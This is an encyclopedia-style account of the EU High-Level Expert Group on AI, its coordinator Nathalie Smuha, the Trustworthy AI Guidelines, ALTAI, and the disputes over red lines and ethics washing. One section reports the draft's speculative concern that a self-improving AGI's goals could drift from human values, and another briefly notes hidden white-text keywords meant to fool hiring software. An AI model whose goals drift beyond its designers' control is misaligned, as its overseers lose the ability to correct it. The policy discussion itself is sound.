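# Nathalie Smuha and the EU High-Level Expert Group on AI

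## The expert group and the work of its coordinator

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence (AI HLEG) was a panel of 52 experts who advised the European Commission, the executive body of the European Union, from June 2018 to July 2020. It is best known for the Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI (the Guidelines), published in April 2019. The Guidelines are not legally binding, but their ideas later influenced the EU's AI Act. Nathalie Smuha, a lawyer and philosopher, was the group's Coordinator for about its first year. She worked for the Commission and was not one of the 52 experts. She organised the group's business and was its named contact.

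### The mandate

The group grew out of the Commission's strategy for AI, a policy paper of 25 April 2018 titled *Artificial Intelligence for Europe*. Smuha (2019) explains in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* that the strategy had three pillars: more investment in AI, preparation for social and economic change, and an adequate ethical and legal framework. At the group's opening meeting, Khalil Rouhana, deputy head of DG Connect, the Commission department for digital policy, said that Europe lagged behind the United States and Asia in stepping up investment and that the Commission wanted funding to reach €20 billion a year after 2020 (European Commission, *Minutes of the 1st Meeting*, 2018). The group that was to write the ethical guidance was therefore also advising, from the first day, on how Europe should catch up.

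Commission expert groups cannot make law. According to Smuha, around 700 are active. They write opinions and reports, and the Commission uses what it likes from them but rarely responds with a formal policy paper. In the official register, which EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) reproduces, the Commission classed the AI HLEG as informal and temporary and put DG Connect in charge. The call for members ran from 9 March to 9 April 2018, closing before the strategy came out.

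The Commission wanted two documents from the group. The Guidelines were for the people and organisations that build, deploy or use AI. The Policy and Investment Recommendations were for EU institutions and national governments, and could propose new laws. The group also had to steer the European AI Alliance, an online forum that anyone could join. At the first meeting, someone asked whether an ethical framework was enough and wanted the mandate to include a parallel legal framework to protect consumers. According to the Commission's summary, the officials conceded that implementation would have to cover legal protections, but the Guidelines stayed non-binding.

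### The members

In a set of slides, Metzinger (2019), a philosopher who sat on the group, counted 23 members from companies, 19 from academia and 10 from civil society. Companies were the largest bloc, at 44 per cent, and critics later faulted the group for this. Civil society covered consumer organisations, NGOs and trade unions. Smuha adds that the members came from 28 countries and that 44 per cent were women.

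Forty-four of the group's 52 members came to its first meeting, in Brussels on 27 June 2018. Rouhana announced that Pekka Ala-Pietilä, one of the members, had been appointed chair, handed over the rest of the meeting to him, and then asked for volunteers to lead two working groups, one for each document. By September Nozha Boujemaa and Barry O'Sullivan were vice-chairs. Boujemaa coordinated the Guidelines and O'Sullivan the Recommendations.

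### What the Coordinator did

The minutes of that first meeting list Smuha as one of ten officials from DG Connect. Her only agenda item was a presentation of the European AI Alliance, which by then had a thousand members. She asked the experts to take an active part in the Alliance.

The best evidence of her daily work comes from the slides for the group's meeting in Helsinki on 8 and 9 October 2018 (AI HLEG, 2018). Two members served as rapporteurs for each part of the two documents, leading a sub-group and writing the text. For the Guidelines, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Nicolas Petit were responsible for the core values, Virginia Dignum and Jean-François Gagné for implementation, Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl and Saskia Steinacker for a checklist, and Thomas Metzinger and Urs Bergmann for a part titled "Red Lines". Rapporteurs could ask McKinsey, Accenture and others for help with facts. They had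 to send their sections "to Nathalie" by 21 October, after which a master version would be circulated for comment. Two more rounds of writing followed, with deadlines of 16 November and 3 December.

Members also sent Smuha their ideas for an opening "vision", which the chairs, not the Coordinator, were to compile and synthesise. There is no such instruction for the master version. Joining sections by several pairs of authors involves dealing with overlaps and clashing terms, and Smuha may have settled some of these and passed the rest to the vice-chairs. According to the same slides, she was also the contact for dietary requests for the dinner with member states.

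The AI HLEG's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018) lists Smuha as the contact on its imprint page, with the title "AI HLEG Coordinator", and the final Guidelines do the same. Both also carry a disclaimer that Commission staff "facilitated" the preparation but the views are the group's. The disclaimer establishes that the group is responsible for the text. It is weaker evidence of who wrote which parts, since an institution would print it whether its staff had only arranged meetings or had redrafted whole pages.

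Staff helped record the group's debates. The European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018), a summary, draws on volunteer rapporteurs' reports and officials' notes. Readers can also use it to trace one change of wording to the experts. The working term at the time was "Trusted AI", but some of them preferred "trustworthy" because trust has to be earned by showing good results. "Trusted" was still on the Helsinki slides in October, but by December the draft had "Trustworthy" in its title.

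There is no comparable record of Smuha's contributions. Nothing in the minutes, the workshop report or the slides attributes a principle, phrase or compromise to her, and her own paper recounts the group's arguments without describing her part in them. She may have influenced the text, but whether she did is unknown.

Before joining the Commission, Smuha was a lawyer in private practice, admitted to the bar in Brussels and New York, according to the OECD's undated profile, *Nathalie Smuha*. She was at DG Connect by 27 June 2018 and was still the named contact on 8 April 2019, when the Guidelines came out. By August 2019 she was a researcher and assistant lecturer at the law faculty of KU Leuven in Belgium and wrote of the coordinator's post in the past tense, so she must have left between those two dates. The European Commission extended the group's mandate by a year after June 2019, and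 the group closed in July 2020, well after she left, with the final version of its assessment list. The OECD now places her at the University of Toronto's Faculty of Law and lists her Leuven positions among earlier ones.

### Consensus on a short timetable

Under its Rules of Procedure, the group adopted documents by consensus. Smuha sees this as a safeguard because no interest group could impose its view by outvoting the rest. In a footnote, however, she notes that under the Commission's standard rules, a group that fails to reach consensus goes on to a vote. A determined minority could therefore delay a text without being sure of blocking it.

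Each member also had the right to withhold a signature and write a dissenting opinion, but none of the 52 did. On the first page of the Guidelines, they stated that not every member necessarily agreed with every sentence. They had agreed on the document as a whole, so their signatures are poor evidence that they all agreed on any one paragraph.

The group met nine times before it adopted the Guidelines, the last time on 18 and 19 March 2019. Smuha's list of the meetings gets two dates wrong. She dates the first meeting to 28 June 2018, but the minutes give 27 June. She also puts the Helsinki meeting in October 2019, after the journal had accepted her paper. The Helsinki slides confirm that it took place in October 2018.

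Nine months was not unusual for an expert group, but this one had a second report to write and was far larger than most. Smuha compares it with a Commission group on digital change and labour markets, which also had nine months but only nine members. Some of the heaviest criticism of the deadline came from the experts themselves. They had hoped to test their assessment list on a few real cases before publishing it, but ran out of time and persuaded the Commission to run a pilot afterwards. Members' interest was also uneven. In Helsinki the chairs complained of "only low interest" in the sub-groups on the public sector and on citizens, and called the public sector a crucial subject.

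The group published its draft on 18 December 2018 and invited comments from anyone, including people outside the Alliance. The consultation closed on 1 February 2019 with over 500 responses, according to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2018). Before it closed, the Commission discussed the draft with religious and non-confessional organisations on 9 January (European Commission, 2019). The European Commission's *Towards a Trustworthy AI "Made in Europe"* reports that representatives of national ministries met the experts on 22 January and welcomed the draft as a guide for their own strategies.

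The group could act on comments that agreed with each other. Several people asked what to do when two principles conflict, and the final text has a section on such trade-offs. Others objected to the slogan "Trustworthy AI made in Europe" because people in Europe need the same protection from systems built elsewhere, and the group widened its aim to all AI used in Europe. But some comments contradicted each other. Some readers found the draft too gloomy about AI and others found it too hopeful, a disagreement that had already divided the experts.

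### The dispute over general AI

That subject was machines that did not exist. Smuha defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a machine able to understand or learn any intellectual task that a human can. The draft defines an artificial moral agent as a system that reaches moral judgments by itself and then acts on them. The question was whether guidelines for people building recommendation engines and medical software in 2019 should warn about either.

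The December draft has no part called "Red Lines"; the closest is a section on "critical concerns", such as citizen scoring and autonomous weapons. At the start of that section, the AI HLEG acknowledges that its members had not agreed how far these areas raise concerns. It also acknowledges that Section 5.5, on "potential longer-term concerns", is "highly controversial".

The argument of section 5.5 starts from a concession. All AI of the day was specific to one domain and needed skilled people to set its targets, so anything beyond that was speculation. The probability of the worst scenarios might be very low. The harm, however, could in some cases be very high, and a risk assessment has to look at both. The draft gives three examples and argues for each in a note:

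- Artificial consciousness might create large amounts of suffering in machines, and some machines might then have a claim to rights.
- Moral agents would make it hard to keep responsibility in human hands.
- An AGI that builds its own, more powerful successors might drift away from human values even if its designers had built those values in with care, because nothing guarantees that goals survive repeated self-modification.

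The draft therefore concludes that society should keep such possibilities in view and fund research into them, including "black swans", which it defines as events so rare that science cannot compute their probability. A sceptic could object that without a probability, one cannot weigh a risk in the usual way, by multiplying likelihood by damage. A defender could reply that the draft called only for research, not a ban, and that it is reasonable to pay for research when the odds are unknown.

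According to Smuha, most members accepted that long-term risks deserve assessment, but they disagreed on whether AGI and moral agents were such risks, that is, whether they could plausibly come about. This was difficult for a group that works by consensus, because drafters cannot soften a belief about what is possible the way they can soften a recommendation until everyone accepts it. The group had asked for input on this point in its public consultation, but the responses were divided in the same way.

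Smuha says that the most controversial points often did not split the members by stakeholder group, such as companies against academics. Her other example is the principle of beneficence, the duty to do good, which was in the draft but not in the final list of principles. At least one member, Jaan Tallinn, had a long-standing interest in extreme risks and had co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge. CSER's *EU Ethics Guidelines published* (2019) records that two more people from the centre contributed advice. There is no record of who argued for what in the meetings.

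The debate went on until the last hour of the last meeting. The final Guidelines still include the passage on longer-term concerns, at the end of the list of critical concerns, but in a shorter and more guarded form. It still refers to unknown unknowns and black swans. The three examples, AGI, artificial consciousness and moral agents, have moved to a footnote, where the group notes that some people count them among the long-term concerns and many others think them unrealistic. The arguments about suffering, responsibility and drifting goals are gone, and a call to reassess these topics regularly replaces the call to invest in research.

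Both camps could sign that wording without a dissenting opinion. Members who took AGI seriously kept a heading and a commitment to revisit the subject, and the sceptics had their doubt in print. Readers of the final text learn that experts disagree, but very little about why. Smuha does not say who came up with the wording.

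## What the group meant by trustworthy AI

In the final Guidelines, trustworthy AI must meet three conditions throughout its life. It must be lawful, complying with all applicable laws and regulations. It must be ethical, adhering to ethical principles and values. And it must be robust, both technically and socially, because AI can do harm even when everyone involved means well. The group considered each condition necessary but not sufficient on its own. For example, a program that sets insurance prices could be legal and accurate and still exploit people who have no time to shop around. Smuha applies the conditions to the "actors and processes" involved in AI systems, so they cover the insurer as well as its software.

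The Guidelines give guidance only on ethics and robustness, so a company could follow them without learning whether its product was legal. The group assumed that anyone who builds or uses AI already obeys the law, and warned that following the Guidelines was no substitute for doing so.

In its draft of December 2018, the AI HLEG gave trustworthy AI two components, "ethical purpose" and technical robustness, and counted compliance with regulation as part of ethical purpose. The final version makes lawfulness a separate condition, which is clearer because an act can be legal and still wrong. But lawfulness comes first in the definition and is the only condition that the Guidelines do not explain.

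### Fundamental rights as law and as morality

The group based its ethics on the fundamental rights in the EU Charter and in human rights treaties. It picked out five families of rights that matter most for AI: human dignity; individual freedom; democracy, justice and the rule of law; equality and non-discrimination; and citizens' rights in their dealings with the state.

The Guidelines place these rights under both the "lawful" and the "ethical" conditions, because they are law that people can enforce in court and also moral claims that everyone has simply by being human, even where no court would enforce them. The Charter applies to EU institutions, and to member states when they implement EU law, so a private company will often fall outside it. If dignity is also a moral claim, the company still has to respect it.

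The draft includes an example of deriving a rule from a right. Respect for dignity means that every human being has value. If people have value, they should be free to make choices about their own lives, which is the principle of autonomy. To choose freely, they need enough information, which leads to informed consent. The AI HLEG admitted that the relationship only looks linear and that values often come before rights.

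The history of the principles supports that admission. The draft took its five principles from AI4People, a project that had surveyed dozens of existing ethical principles for AI, sorted them under four headings from medical ethics, and added a fifth, explicability. One of the project's authors, Virginia Dignum, was also a rapporteur for the Guidelines. So the principles existed before anyone in the group derived them from the Charter. That does not make them wrong, but the derivation is better read as a check that they fit European law than as a proof.

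### From five principles to four

The final Guidelines have four principles:

- Respect for human autonomy: AI should not coerce, deceive or manipulate people, and they must be able to keep control over their own lives.
- Prevention of harm: AI should neither cause harm nor make it worse. This covers mental as well as physical harm, and also the natural environment.
- Fairness: benefits and costs should be justly distributed, without unfair bias, and people must be able to contest a decision and obtain redress.
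- Explicability: people should know what a system is for and what it can do, and those whom it affects should get an explanation of its decisions as far as possible.

The group dropped the principle of beneficence, or "do good". In the draft, it covered aims as varied as "wealth maximization", peace and the UN's development goals. A duty to do good is also much harder to impose on every product than a duty to avoid harm. It would be odd to call a harmless program that sorts holiday photos untrustworthy because it doesn't promote world peace. Some of the principle's content remained at the level below the principles, as a requirement on societal and environmental well-being.

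### From ten requirements to seven

Principles this general give engineers little practical guidance, so the Guidelines derive seven key requirements from them. The draft had ten, and most of the reduction came from merging pairs. The right-hand column below matches the two lists by subject.

| Key requirement | What it includes | Closest requirements in the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, human agency, human oversight | Respect for human autonomy; governance of AI autonomy |
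| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability, reproducibility | Robustness; safety |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy, quality and integrity of data, access to data | Respect for privacy; data governance |
| Transparency | Traceability, explainability, communication | Transparency |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, taking part in design | Non-discrimination; design for all |
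| Societal and environmental well-being | Sustainability, social impact, society and democracy | None |
| Accountability | Auditability, reporting of negative impact, trade-offs, redress | Accountability |

### An example: software that ranks job applicants

Suppose a company receives 4,000 applications for 40 jobs. It buys software that scores every applicant and passes the 200 with the highest scores to a recruiter. The questions below come from ALTAI, the final version of the group's assessment list.

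The company should assess the effect on fundamental rights before it starts on the seven requirements. The AI HLEG's *Fundamental Rights*, a page of the online version, includes sample questions on whether the system could discriminate on grounds such as sex, ethnic origin, disability or age, and whether the organisation has processes to test for such bias and correct it. Another is whether the system could limit a person's freedom to join a union, which is relevant here because the ranking program also reads applicants' social media.

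For human agency and oversight, the company has to decide who controls the software. The Guidelines distinguish three arrangements. With a human in the loop, a person can intervene in every decision, so a recruiter would look at each applicant before the score took effect. With a human on the loop, people can intervene during design and then monitor the system in operation, for instance by checking a sample of rejections every week. With a human in command, people oversee the system's overall effects and decide whether and when to use it. The group thought a human in the loop was often neither possible nor desirable. Here the recruiter is in the loop for 200 applicants and absent for the other 3,800, who are the most likely to have a complaint. ALTAI also includes a question about over-reliance, which matters because a recruiter in a hurry may treat the ranking as the decision.

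Technical robustness and safety covers attacks as well as ordinary mistakes. One question is whether the organisation has assessed the risk of malicious use or misuse, such as applicants hiding keywords in white text on a white page, where only the software will find them. The company should also check whether the same CV gets the same score twice.

Under privacy and data governance, the company has to ask whether it needs a formal data protection assessment. It also has to examine the data the software learned from, probably its own past hiring decisions. The AI HLEG's draft made the doubtful claim that in large enough data sets human mistakes "will be diluted" because correct actions usually outnumber them. This works for random mistakes. But if recruiters marked women down for 20 years, a larger data set only contains more of those biased decisions, as the group recognised in the draft's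 own section on discrimination. In the final version the group dropped the claim about dilution and told developers to deal with bias and errors before training.

Transparency requires the company to trace which data led to a recommendation, explain the result and be open about the system's limits. Applicants should know that software is ranking them.

The requirement of diversity, non-discrimination and fairness means the company has to ask which definition of fairness the developers chose and whether they considered others. The developers might want equal shares of men and women among the 200, or scores that predict performance equally well for both, and software can satisfy one definition and fail the other. The company also has to check that applicants with disabilities can use the system, and ask whether a wide range of stakeholders took part in its design.

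Societal and environmental well-being extends the inquiry beyond the company. ALTAI has questions about energy use and about the loss of skills among workers, here the recruiters. If every large employer in a city buys the same product, an applicant it scores badly will be rejected by all of them, a problem the company could hardly detect alone.

Accountability means that an outsider can audit the system and that a rejected applicant can seek a remedy. According to the draft, remedies should fit the harm. If a system wrongly refuses to reimburse a medicine, money may be enough, but after discrimination, an explanation and an apology may matter at least as much.

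### When the requirements conflict

The company may be unable to satisfy all seven at once. To test whether the software disadvantages ethnic minorities, it needs to know applicants' ethnicity, which it should avoid collecting to protect their privacy. The draft mentioned this tension between correcting bias and protecting privacy, and recommended documenting the trade-off and having an ethics expert at hand.

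The final Guidelines give a harder example, predictive policing, in which software forecasts where crimes will happen or who might commit them. This may prevent harm by reducing crime, but it can also conflict with human autonomy if it involves surveillance that restricts people's liberty and privacy. The group did not say which principle should take priority. It wanted decision-makers to identify the interests at stake, weigh the risks to fundamental rights, record their reasons and be accountable for the result. Some rights, such as human dignity, are absolute, and nobody may trade them away. If no ethically acceptable trade-off exists, the system should not proceed in that form.

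This last rule is the strictest in the framework, and it rules out the common excuse that a harm was unavoidable given the design. But it applies only to a system "in that form", so a police force could give up lists of suspects, keep its forecasts for neighbourhoods, and argue that it now has a different system. The Guidelines also let the organisation judge whether an acceptable trade-off exists, and a police force that has just paid for the software is poorly placed to conclude that none exists.

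### Can a machine be trustworthy?

Thomas Metzinger, a philosopher who had been a rapporteur for the "Red Lines", attacked the framework's central term in April 2019, the week the Guidelines came out. In the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's extracts from *"Ethics washing" made in Europe*, he calls trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" because only humans can be trustworthy or untrustworthy. He still thought the Guidelines were the best in the world on the subject, but they were a compromise and he was not proud of them.

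Metzinger's argument draws on an ordinary distinction between trusting and relying. People rely on a ladder, and if it breaks they are hurt but not betrayed. We trust only those who can have good or bad intentions towards us. He also worries that an untrustworthy company or government with good, robust AI will be more effective at behaving badly. He concludes that talk of trustworthy AI is really about developing future markets, with ethics as decoration.

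The Guidelines address the conceptual point in their glossary. The group concedes there that trust is not usually ascribed to machines, but says it should extend to all the people and processes involved in a system's life, and compares AI with aviation, nuclear power and food safety. Someone who boards a plane trusts the airline, the mechanics and the inspectors, and "trustworthy aviation" is a reasonable shorthand for all of that. The draft had already listed trust in the technology, in laws, and in business and public governance.

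*High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) reads the text differently. It says the group took for granted that people can place trust in an AI system itself, which it calls a "non-trivial assumption". The text gives this reading some support, because the group wrote about the trustworthiness of the AI system as well as that of the people around it, and most of the requirements describe what "AI systems" should do.

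The answer succeeds as a defence of the term. If trustworthiness also depends on the people and organisations, Metzinger's dishonest company does not have trustworthy AI, however well its software works. But the answer does much less to address his practical worry. Passengers can trust aviation because inspectors can ground a plane and investigators publish what went wrong. The Guidelines created no such inspectors, so in 2019 the dishonest company could still describe its AI as trustworthy without anyone being responsible for checking the claim.

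### The pilot and ALTAI

The group published the first version of its assessment list without trying it out. According to the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), the pilot that the members had asked for ran from 26 June to 1 December 2019. Organisations could register for a survey, give an in-depth interview or post their experiences on the European AI Alliance. DataEthics.eu's *New assessment list for trustworthy AI* reports fifty interviews with selected companies and separate questionnaires for technical and non-technical people. The European Commission's *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020) puts the total at over 350 stakeholders. Most of them had volunteered, so the group probably heard more from organisations that already cared about the subject than from those that did not.

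The group presented ALTAI on 17 July 2020, about a year after Smuha had left. The AI HLEG's website *The Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* summarises the feedback under feasibility, content, structure and the relation to existing rules. The group shortened the list, removed duplicate questions, cut adjectives that were open to interpretation, and added jumps so that users could skip questions that did not apply. It also separated legal obligations from recommendations, which is useful because the document the list is based on leaves the law aside.

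The AI HLEG's *How to complete ALTAI* advises organisations to form a team of developers, data scientists, buyers, lawyers, managers and the staff who will work with the system. None of these roles represents the people the system will judge, such as job applicants. Some of the questions in the web version only gather a description of the system, some feed into recommendations, and some ask the team to rate its own compliance. The team then receives a chart of its ratings on the seven requirements. The results are confidential, and the group does not guarantee that a system that has been through the process is compliant.

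### What happened when researchers used it

ALTAI scores are therefore a team's opinions of its own work. *Trustworthy Data-driven Chronological Age Estimation from Panoramic Dental Images* (2026) describes AgeX, a system that estimates people's age from dental X-rays. The system's lowest ALTAI scores were 3.66 for human agency and oversight and 3.75 for societal and environmental well-being. In response, the developers added a disclaimer to the software that affirms respect for human autonomy. They also discussed ways to reduce the system's environmental footprint, and decided that the other five requirements called for no changes. The disclaimer does little to improve oversight, since it gives users no new way to question or overrule an estimate.

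In *Augmented intelligence with voice assistance and automated machine learning in Industry 5.0* (2025), a team of business and technical people assessed a voice assistant for industry. The same two requirements scored lowest, and privacy and data governance scored highest. ALTAI produced no recommendations for the two weak areas, which the paper attributes to possible limitations of the tool. The questionnaire's design may explain this, since ratings and recommendations come from different questions and a team can rate itself poorly without triggering any advice.

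Meeting a requirement also does not guarantee that users will trust the resulting system. In a case study in *Towards an Evaluation Framework for Explainable Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2025), radiologists and other specialists saw an AI system's reading of an X-ray image with an explanation, and rated how much they trusted each. The interface met the requirement on human agency and oversight because it made clear that AI was in use. The specialists still did not fully trust the model, so the researchers returned to the first phase of development to make it more reliable. That was sensible, but doctors can distrust a good system or trust a bad one, so their trust does not prove whether a system is good.

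A different test is whether the seven requirements cover the right concerns. Bayerl et al. (2026), in *Operational ethics guidelines on use cases related to human behaviour and cognition*, developed principles from the bottom up with practitioners in six European use cases. They found that the resulting 12 principles and 37 components matched ALTAI well, although auditability, for example, received more weight in some cases, and safety or the loss of skills in others. This is decent evidence that the list omits no major concern, but practitioners in Europe may have named these concerns partly because they had already encountered them in the Guidelines.

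The more serious complaint is that ALTAI gives organisations little guidance on what to do with their answers. In *The assessment list for trustworthy artificial intelligence* (2023), Radclyffe, Ribeiro and Wortham set out to review the tool as a whole because earlier research had mostly looked at particular applications. *E-LENS* (2025), drawing on a review of ALTAI's strengths and weaknesses, reports that the tool takes no account of how far an organisation has got with AI ethics and offers few recommendations that industry can act on.

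Some researchers in medicine have started to fill in the missing part themselves. *Clinical AI is Not (Yet) Trustworthy-But It Could Be* uses ALTAI as a "procedural anchor" for putting principles into practice in clinics. *Ethical Considerations on Artificial Intelligence, Health and Health Care* goes further and matches the requirements to evidence that a hospital could ask to see. Evidence of human oversight includes controls that let a doctor overrule the system and a display of its uncertainty. Evidence of robustness includes reports from people who have deliberately tried to break the system. An outsider can check whether this evidence exists but cannot check a score of 3.66 in the same way.

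## Smuha's 2019 paper on ethics guidelines and law

In August 2019, four months after the Guidelines came out, Smuha published her paper on them in *Computer Law Review International*, a journal for lawyers. She had left the Commission by then, and she says in the opening footnote that she is writing in her own name. The paper is both an insider's account and a defence. Smuha had organised the meetings and knew things that outsiders did not, but she also had a stake in how people judged the result. Her critics accept most of her facts but disagree with the conclusions she draws from them.

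### The argument

Smuha was responding to the charge of ethics washing, which she defines as using ethical principles as a substitute for regulation in order to avoid binding rules. She refers to Wagner's essay *Ethics as an Escape from Regulation*. Under this definition, a company that follows voluntary guidelines is ethics washing if it does so to prevent a law from being passed, but not if it does so because no law exists yet.

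Her defence has four premises:

- Governing AI takes both ethics and law. Neither is sufficient, and neither can replace the other.
- Many EU laws already apply to AI, the Commission reviews them periodically, and nobody has declared a moratorium on new ones.
- The Commission asked the group for non-binding guidelines, and an expert group has no power to write binding ones. Criticism of their status is therefore misplaced or, at the very least, "wrongly addressed".
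- The Commission also asked the same group for the Recommendations, in which the group called for binding rules.

Smuha concludes that the Guidelines do not replace regulation. She compares critics who look only at the Guidelines to someone who walks through a flowering meadow and looks at a single flower.

According to the Guidelines, ethics is needed as well as law because laws can lag behind technology, fall out of step with ethical norms or be badly suited to a problem. Law is also needed because guidelines are voluntary, and Smuha concedes that following them could become an "empty PR-exercise". She argues that anyone who faults ethics guidelines for not being law is confusing the two, the same mistake that critics had found in the group's draft. This answers some critics, but others could understand the difference and still think that the Commission should have started with the law.

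As evidence that the law was developing, Smuha cites a second expert group, which the Commission set up in 2018 to look at liability and new technologies. She also cites a promise by Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's incoming president, to propose legislation on AI within her first 100 days in office.

The point about the mandate is correct but limited. The Commission decided that the Guidelines would be non-binding, but the group decided how specific and strict they would be, so a complaint that they are vague is rightly directed at the group.

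### The legal task force

Many commenters on the December draft thought it mixed up ethics and law. If a document lists non-discrimination among the ethical principles a company may choose to adopt, a careless reader could conclude that non-discrimination is optional. According to Smuha, the group set up a small "legal task force" to review the text and remove this risk.

The task force separated "lawful" from "ethical" in the definition of trustworthy AI and clarified that fundamental rights belong under both. It stressed that many of the principles are already law, and that signing up to guidelines does not exempt anyone from it. The legal blog Inside Privacy noticed that the final version contained more about existing legislation. But Smuha acknowledges that part of the work was only a change of emphasis. The AI HLEG had already written in its December draft that the Guidelines were not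 a substitute for regulation and were not meant to deter it.

Molavi Vasse'i (2019), a lawyer who replied to Smuha in the journal's next issue, thought that the confusion had survived. The subtitle of the reply, *The Ethical Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, calls the Guidelines "a procrastination of effective law enforcement". Molavi Vasse'i objects that the same requirement, such as data protection, appears as both a binding norm and a non-binding ethical principle, and that companies might take this as a weakening of the law. Molavi Vasse'i thinks it would have been clearer to treat ethical design and robustness as preconditions for a system to be lawful.

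A duty can be both legal and moral, like the duty not to steal. But a company's compliance officer needs to know which sentences in the Guidelines the company must obey by law, and the Guidelines do not mark them.

The digital rights organisation Access Now had a related complaint, about Smuha's premise that EU law already applies to AI. In *Laying down the law on AI*, which Fanny Hidvegi, one of the 52 experts, co-wrote, Access Now asked the Commission to map the existing laws that apply to AI and identify the gaps, since the Guidelines leave out the legal component entirely. It accepted open-ended ethical reflection, but only after an organisation has met every legal and human rights requirement. It also argued, in Smuha's favour, that the principles should be easier to turn into law later because they rest on rights in the EU Charter.

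Molavi Vasse'i also doubts that ethics codes have any effect, and the premise that ethics is necessary would be undermined if they don't. The reply cites an experiment in which 63 software engineering students and 105 professional developers responded to scenarios involving ethical decisions. Some had seen the code of ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional body, and others had not. The researchers found no statistically significant difference in any scenario, for students or professionals. This is stronger evidence against codes that people read once than against an assessment list that a team works through while building a product, although as of 2019 nobody had shown that such a list worked either.

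### The "red lines"

The most damaging critic was Thomas Metzinger, because he had served on the expert group. Haggstrom (2019), in *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, quotes at length from Metzinger's April 2019 op-ed. Haggstrom, a Swedish mathematician, had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group did not use, and shared his disappointment. Metzinger accused industry of cultivating ethical debates "to buy time" and to prevent or delay regulation. Times Higher Education reported that he gave university leaders the same warning at a conference in Paris.

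His verdict on the text was more mixed than the phrase "ethics washing" suggests. He called its legal anchoring in European fundamental values excellent and its choice of abstract principles "at least acceptable", but he thought the group had destroyed its substance on long-term risks, concrete applications and case studies.

In *No red lines*, Klöver and Fanta recount what happened, based on interviews with members. The group had asked Metzinger and Urs Bergmann, a machine-learning expert at the online retailer Zalando, to define things that nobody should do with AI in Europe. After several workshops, they returned with a list that included research on autonomous weapons, citizen scoring as practised in China, automated identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. According to Metzinger, industry members then pushed to remove the term "red lines" from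 the whole document. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, attributed the removal to Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, head of the technology lobby DigitalEurope. Bonefeld-Dahl declined to comment.

The group's own papers confirm part of this. The slides of October 2018 included a planned part titled "Red Lines", but by 18 December the draft had "critical concerns" instead. The term disappeared within about ten weeks, before the public had seen any version. The papers do not show who asked for the change. Metzinger and Pachl agree with each other, but both were on the losing side.

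All four subjects survived in the draft. They lost most of their force, because a red line tells a company to stop and a critical concern only tells it to take care:

- On identification, the AI HLEG wrote that face recognition without a clear legal warrant "raises strong concerns", and that the default assumption should be that people have not consented. It also listed desirable uses, such as detecting fraud.
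- On covert AI, it came close to a rule. People must always know whether they are dealing with a human or a machine, and developers and deployers are responsible for making sure of it.
- On scoring, the heading covers only mass scoring "without consent in deviation of Fundamental Rights". With those qualifications, a government could argue that its own scheme falls outside.
- On autonomous weapons, it supported the European Parliament's call for a legally binding position, but noted that such weapons can also reduce collateral damage.

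The softening continued after the December draft. That draft did contain one outright prohibition. In its passage on citizens' rights, the group wrote that citizens "should never be subject to systematic scoring by government". The corresponding passage of the final Guidelines has only a general statement that AI could harm citizens' rights, which need safeguarding. The list of concerns also moved from the draft's chapter on ethical purpose to the very end of the final version, next to a list of beneficial opportunities.

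Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that the final document no longer contained any non-negotiable principles. Taken literally, this is wrong, since the final text forbids trading away absolute rights such as human dignity. But he has a point about applications, because the principles don't settle whether, for example, a company should sell face recognition to shopping centres. The company would have to apply them and decide for itself.

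Despite his criticism of the Guidelines, Metzinger comes close to Smuha's view that prohibitions are a job for lawmakers. In the extracts published by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, he calls the Guidelines "lukewarm, short-sighted and deliberately vague" and says that, realistically, only the new Commission could now develop convincing red lines.

### Industry's weight and the rule of consensus

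Companies held 23 of the 52 seats. Klöver and Fanta also counted lobbying associations, which brought the total to 26, or half the seats. They counted only four experts in ethics and said the software company SAP had three voices: an employee, DigitalEurope, of which SAP is a member, and the group's chair, who sat on SAP's supervisory board. Pachl pointed out that the group had no academic expert on data protection. Access Now wrote of a "majority of business representatives", but neither count shows a majority.

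One of Smuha's two replies is that the consensus rule kept any bloc from imposing its view. This is a good answer to the worry that companies might insert something, but it does little to address the worry that they might take something out, because under consensus a bloc can hold out until a sentence it objects to is removed. If the group had fallen back on a vote, 26 members acting together could still have denied a majority to any prohibition. They would not necessarily have acted together, since Bergmann, for example, worked for a company and helped to write the red lines.

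Smuha also replies in a footnote that the sharpest disagreements, such as those over AGI and beneficence, often did not follow stakeholder lines. The official papers do not record who took which side, but there is independent support for her claim on AGI. Klöver and Fanta report that two academics, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi, threatened to withdraw if the concerns about long-term risks stayed in. Metzinger, also an academic, wanted them in.

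Smuha's footnote and Metzinger's story can both be true, because her examples do not include the red lines. The only accounts from members about the red lines describe industry on one side and its critics on the other.

### The Recommendations as evidence

Smuha's main evidence that the High-Level Expert Group on AI did not want ethics to replace law is the group's second document, *Policy and investment recommendations for trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2019). It appeared on 26 June, less than three months after the Guidelines. Half of its chapters cover the areas where AI should bring benefits (society, companies, the public sector and research), and the other half cover what Europe needs to achieve those benefits (data and infrastructure, skills, regulation and money).

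In several of its 33 recommendations, the group sought protection that voluntary guidelines could not provide. It proposed a ban on using AI to score individuals on a mass scale, and limits on the surveillance of individuals. It also raised the possibility of requiring AI systems to identify themselves as AI, and of a right to information when a public authority relies on AI for a decision. The prohibition on scoring had been dropped from the Guidelines, but the group restored it in this document for lawmakers. Molavi Vasse'i wrote in October that the group "could not agree to ban" such practices. This was true of the Guidelines, but by then the group had proposed a ban on mass scoring.

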